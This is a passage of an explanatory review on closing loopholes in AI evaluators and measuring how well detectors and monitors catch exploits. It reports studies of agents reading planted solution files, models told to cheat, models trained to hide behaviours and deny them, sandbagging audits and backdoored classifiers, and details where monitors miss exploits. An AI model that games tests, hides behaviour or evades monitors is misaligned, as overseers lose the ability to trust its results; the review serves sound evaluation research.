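Zeng and colleagues stopped after 15 rounds, or sooner if the attacking model found no more exploits in its allowed attempts. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one making the repairs, did on 102 tasks. The attackers were told to cheat, so these rates don't show how often models cheat without such instructions.

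| State of the evaluator | Attacks that succeeded without seeing its code | Attacks that succeeded after seeing its code | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Most of the benefit for agents that can't see the evaluator's code came from the separate environment and the first few rounds, but 15 rounds were not enough for agents that can see it. The researchers also tried collecting up to 15 exploits first and repairing them all at once, with the same safeguards. Attackers who saw the code then succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% after repeated rounds. As with Krcah's creatures, some loopholes became apparent only after a repair had closed the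 easier ones.

Before considering the repair finished, a reviewer should repeat the old exploit and also let agents attempt the repaired task from scratch. Luo and colleagues found that these two checks can give different results. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a repair removed the protected material from the project's history, and the old exploit failed. But another copy remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts.

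A few attempts that find no leak are weak evidence that none exists. If one attempt in seven would find a leak, eight attempts would all miss it 29% of the time. After eight clean attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the exploit rate is still 31%. How many attempts are enough depends on how much harm a missed exploit would do.

Honest attempts need to be checked as carefully, to make sure the task is still possible after the repair. In another of Luo and colleagues' cases, agents had to reconstruct a description of a robot, and three models had found the original online. After the researchers blocked internet access, each model made three attempts. Only one of the nine passed, but that was enough to show that the task was still possible. If none had passed, the researchers would have reported that the loophole was closed but the task was not yet ready for use.

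Sometimes it makes more sense to redesign the problem than to keep repairing it. One Terminal Bench task asks an agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues point out that the evaluator can't distinguish this from an ordinary deletion, because it has no access to the underlying disk. Changing the checks wouldn't help without that access.

A finished repair may also need rechecking when the optimiser changes, because a new model can exploit a loophole that the previous one ignored. Among the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both models passed, Luo and colleagues found 25 with violations by Claude Fable 5 but not by the older Opus 4.7, and only one the other way round. The violation rate then fell from 73% for Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1, though the models didn't all run under the same conditions.

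## Measuring how well a detection method works

Reviewers who recheck a repaired problem need to know how many exploits their detection method misses and how many legitimate solutions it wrongly flags. Both figures depend heavily on how researchers test the method.

### A fair test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether heat maps would help its staff find faulty image classifiers. It could train 20 classifiers on X-rays with a planted loophole, such as a printed label on every picture of one disease, and 20 on X-rays without it. Staff would judge each classifier without knowing what the hospital had planted. Half the staff would see heat maps along with the classifiers' answers, and the rest would see only the answers.

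The hospital planted the loophole, so it can mark each judgement right or wrong. It still has to check that the first 20 classifiers rely on the label, since a network can ignore it. The sound classifiers are needed because someone who called everything faulty would otherwise get a perfect result. Comparing against the staff who saw only answers lets the hospital tell whether the heat maps helped.

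Keeping the staff unaware of the label probably matters most. If they suspect it, they can pick an X-ray that has one and look at that corner of the heat map. Otherwise they have to come across such an X-ray, notice the bright corner and realise that it is a problem. If 2% of the X-rays have the label, a random sample of 20 will include none of them about two-thirds of the time. Success on a known fault is therefore weak evidence that the method would reveal an unknown one.

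*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blinded test in which one team looked for language models that underperformed on purpose. Several methods seemed promising, but the researchers tried them only after the test, when they knew which models were underperforming. They don't treat these results as strong evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge. They also couldn't repeat the test with the same team, because it now knew the answers.

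### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a test much like the hospital's. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures for one class.

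A classifier was judged to rely on the planted signal, and so to be faulty, if adding that signal to pictures from other classes moved more than 85% of them to the class with the signal. A classifier counted as sound only if less than 10% of the pictures moved for every signal.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- heat maps
- concept activation, which measures how sensitive a classifier is to a concept, such as the wrist, that the user defines with example pictures
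- training-point ranking, which lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

For heat maps, they measured how similar two maps looked. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table shows the hospital tag results as ranges across four ways of making heat maps.

| Measure | Heat maps compared | Hands | Dogs |
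|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty classifier on tagged pictures, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and sound classifiers on untagged pictures | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm | Faulty and sound classifiers on tagged pictures | 0.51–0.68 | 0.59–0.73 |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Sound classifier on tagged pictures, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |

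Someone who knows about the tag can find it on the faulty classifier's maps. But the last row shows that the maps also highlight the tag when the classifier doesn't use it. For dogs, the first and last rows are so close that a bright tag is little evidence of a fault.

The second row is for a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only pictures without it. High similarity in this row means that the user cannot spot the problem from the maps. Some of the figures are low, so the maps did differ, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they would not reveal the tag. That seems right, because a user with only one classifier has no sound one to compare it with, and a map of an untagged picture cannot highlight the tag. Heat maps did even worse with the blurred background, where similarity to the ideal map was never above 0.35, even for a user who knew about the blur.

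Concept activation identified the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but detected the blur poorly. It was less prone to false alarms than heat maps. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the hand, they couldn't tell the faulty classifiers from the sound ones. They also tried a program that proposes concepts by cutting pictures into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples.

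Training-point ranking worked for all three signals if the user started from a picture that contained the signal. When the classifier was faulty, more of the pictures at the top of the list had the same signal. But the share of top pictures from the correct class, a common measure of the quality of these lists, also rose for faulty classifiers, so a user who relied on it could gain confidence in the wrong model.

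The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible planted signals. The table gives the median answers.

| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
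|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, meaning people were undecided. Training-point ranking lowered the sound classifier's median rating by the same amount, so it may only have made people more cautious. Heat maps and concept activation did not, which suggests that they helped a little.

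### Information that people can't see

A second study from the same year seems to contradict this. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted signal (a square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each type, then judged whether explanations from the other 60 networks came from faulty or sound ones. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 50%.

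| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training pictures | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the 3D shapes, the reader was at least 98% accurate even when the heat maps were of pictures from an unaffected class with no planted signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these maps that would warn a person.

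They also criticise the earlier measures. In a toy example, they compared ideal heat maps with maps of pure noise. The known-signal measure was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, so it barely distinguished useless maps from ideal ones. The divergence score was 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise.

The two studies don't really conflict, because Cardozo and colleagues measured whether an explanation contains evidence of a fault, while Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use it. The trained reader also had a large advantage over a doctor, who would have one classifier and no examples. Nobody described the signal to the reader, but it was trained on labelled explanations from 70 faulty networks with the same signal. Training the reader on squares and stripes and then testing it on noise would be closer to detecting an unknown loophole.

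### Abnormal models

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, asked whether explanations could at least show that something was wrong with a model. They compared 24 abnormal image classifiers with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting points. A model's anomaly score was

(average distance from its maps to the normal models' maps) / (average distance between the normal models' maps).

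A method counted as detecting an abnormal model if the model's average score over 50 pictures was higher than every normal model's. Ten abnormal models came from families with stark faults, most of which noticeably lowered ordinary accuracy. The other 14 had subtle faults, such as a planted cue, training data with one class missing, or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misclassify any picture containing it).

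| Method | Stark faults detected, of 10 | Subtle faults detected, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 7 |

The first four methods produce heat maps. Caricatures are pictures that exaggerate what a layer of the network responds to. Integrated gradients detected all four models with a planted cue but only one of the six backdoors. Caricatures detected every backdoor but only one planted cue, so a user who didn't know the type of fault wouldn't know which method to trust. No method detected the models with a missing class.

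Denain and Steinhardt made the test easy on purpose, so it gives strong evidence against methods that fail but only weak evidence for those that pass. Its normal models differed only in their starting points, whereas real ones differ in other ways too, and half of its backdoors came from tampering with 30% to 50% of the training data.

More recent tests use language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models, but did worse than chat alone on the models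 trained most strongly not to confess.

One hidden behaviour was writing the test answers into programs for impossible problems. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigators still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so these success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

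Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. The activation-reading tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but they gave Karvonen and colleagues' agents no advantage. The researchers suggest that narrow training leaves unusual content in a model's activations, such as a secret word absent from the conversation. A natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt. The tools' descriptions often included both the cause and the behaviour, but when the researchers checked one tool, its descriptions connected the two for only 0.6% of the real causes.

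### Loopholes with automatic labels

For agents, researchers can plant a loophole and have software log each use of it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. Software logged every access to these files, so nobody had to judge from the agents' records whether they had used the loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had introduced the approach in text-based games, with loopholes such as a planted bug or a readable copy of the opponent's instructions.

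The table gives the share of runs in which an agent accessed the files.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid vulnerabilities | Told of a possible leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
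| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The second column of figures shows the most realistic case, because people can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a loophole they don't know about. Asking the agent not to cheat roughly halved the rate for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The log reliably records access to the folder, but access isn't always an exploit. In one run without an instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user and offered to redo the work without them. The notice in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. The log also doesn't record exploits that don't involve the folder, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

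A single planted loophole may not represent others. Four of these models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in another benchmark, where the tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2% of the time on *EvilGenie*. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated the most on Roth and colleagues' tasks and the least on the benchmark with contradictory tests.

Automatic labels could also help researchers evaluate detectors without relying on another detector. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks but uses two language models to identify which runs were exploits, so its overall exploit rate of 57.1% depends partly on those models' classifications.

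### Cheap detectors

A detector that reads every record has to be affordable. Belenky and colleagues trained a network with 14 million parameters on a laptop, using agents' records from *Terminal Wrench*. They estimate that running it costs about a ten-thousandth as much per record as using GPT-5.4. On the same 442 test records, with a threshold that flagged 5% of honest solutions, the network caught 91% of exploits and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. On a larger set, which included runs where agents had been told to cheat but hadn't succeeded by cheating, the network caught 83% of exploits.

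This comparison favours the small detector because it was trained on exploits by the same three agents on other tasks. The detector also depended heavily on the agents' written reasoning. When the researchers removed that text, it caught only 9% of exploits. When they had a language model rewrite the reasoning in neutral terms, the detector missed 7 of 30 exploits it had previously caught.

A language model can also fail on unfamiliar records. In a small test in *BenchShield* (2026), a model read 40 runs without seeing how the grader worked. It did worse than guessing, missing 65% of the exploits and flagging 62.5% of the honest runs.

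A training record doesn't always show whether the grader accepted wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a monitor that has only the record of training with an automatic grader. Suppose the grader accepts the same answers in two cases, but all of them are right in one case and some are wrong in the other. If the training record is the same in both cases, the monitor must raise alarms equally often. To distinguish the cases, it needs separate evidence about which answers are right.

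### How many flags are correct

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 solutions are exploits and the detector flags 5% of the 980 honest ones. It then produces 49 false alarms. The table uses the catch rates that Bercovich and colleagues measured with and without agents' reasoning.

| Exploits caught | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
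|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 16.4 | 49 | 25%, or one in four |
| 44% | 8.8 | 49 | 15%, or about one in seven |

In general, if p is the share of solutions that are exploits, r the share of exploits caught and f the share of honest solutions flagged, the share of flags that are correct is

pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

At the 82% catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.7% for half the flags to be correct. If exploits made up 10% of solutions instead of 2%, about 65% of the flags would be correct without any change to the detector.

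A detector can therefore be poor even when most of its flags are correct. In Biddulph and Carroll's test with hinted questions, 85% of the prompts that the judge flagged led to the exploit at least 40% of the time, but the judge also flagged 54% of the prompts that didn't. The 85% figure was high because nearly all the prompts in that setting encouraged the exploit. If only 2% had, a judge with the same error rates would have been right about fewer than 4% of its flags.

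The flags may still be useful to a reviewer even if only one in four is correct. Checking about 65 flagged solutions is much less work than checking 1,000, and the reviewer can test each one by removing the suspected feature. But a reviewer who treated every flag as proof would wrongly label 49 solutions as exploits.

### The person reading the explanation

An explanation can also change how confident people are, whether or not it is right. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani on how misleading explanations can manipulate users' trust, and a study in which people struggled to find mistakes in a simple model of house prices even though they could see its coefficients.

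Explanations can also mislead AI readers. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that language models relied too much on an agent's own account and on signs that the user agreed with it. When the models detected a hack correctly, they usually quoted particular lines of code.

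Explanations also helped people in two studies. Heat maps raised the number of correct answers in Greydanus and colleagues' student survey, and in Adebayo and colleagues' study, concept activation helped people who had a warning. In both studies, the fault was easy to see once the explanation pointed to it. To measure persuasion separately, researchers could give some participants a convincing explanation taken from a different model. If it raised their confidence as much as the real one did, confidence would be a poor measure of the method.

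### What to report

A report of a detection method's performance should state:

- how many exploits and honest solutions the test included, and where they came from
- whether the users, or the data used to train the detector, had revealed the type of exploit
- what the detector could see, such as reasoning, actions or the evaluator's code
- how many exploits it caught at a stated false-alarm rate
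- how well people or models did from behaviour alone
- results for each type of exploit
- the share of flags that would be correct at the expected rate of exploits.

Reported results need an explanation of how the threshold was chosen. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each judge and environment, because judges use different parts of the scale. On its coding tasks, four judges caught 67% to 87% of exploits with false-alarm rates of 3.5% to 11.1%. When Quan and colleagues used one threshold for every model, false-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. *hacktrace* (2026) reports its threshold well. It sets a threshold on half of the test problems, applies it to the other half, and gives the catch rate at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

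Quan and colleagues also warn against relying on a single AUROC for combined datasets. If the exploits from one source are obvious and the honest solutions from another are plainly harmless, a detector can rank them correctly even if it can't separate exploits from honest solutions within either source.

Small tests also give imprecise estimates of the false-alarm rate. If a detector flags 10 of 200 honest solutions, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 2.4% to 9%. Among 1,000 solutions with 20 exploits, rates in that range would produce between 24 and 88 false alarms. If the detector catches 82% of exploits, between 16% and 41% of its flags would be correct.
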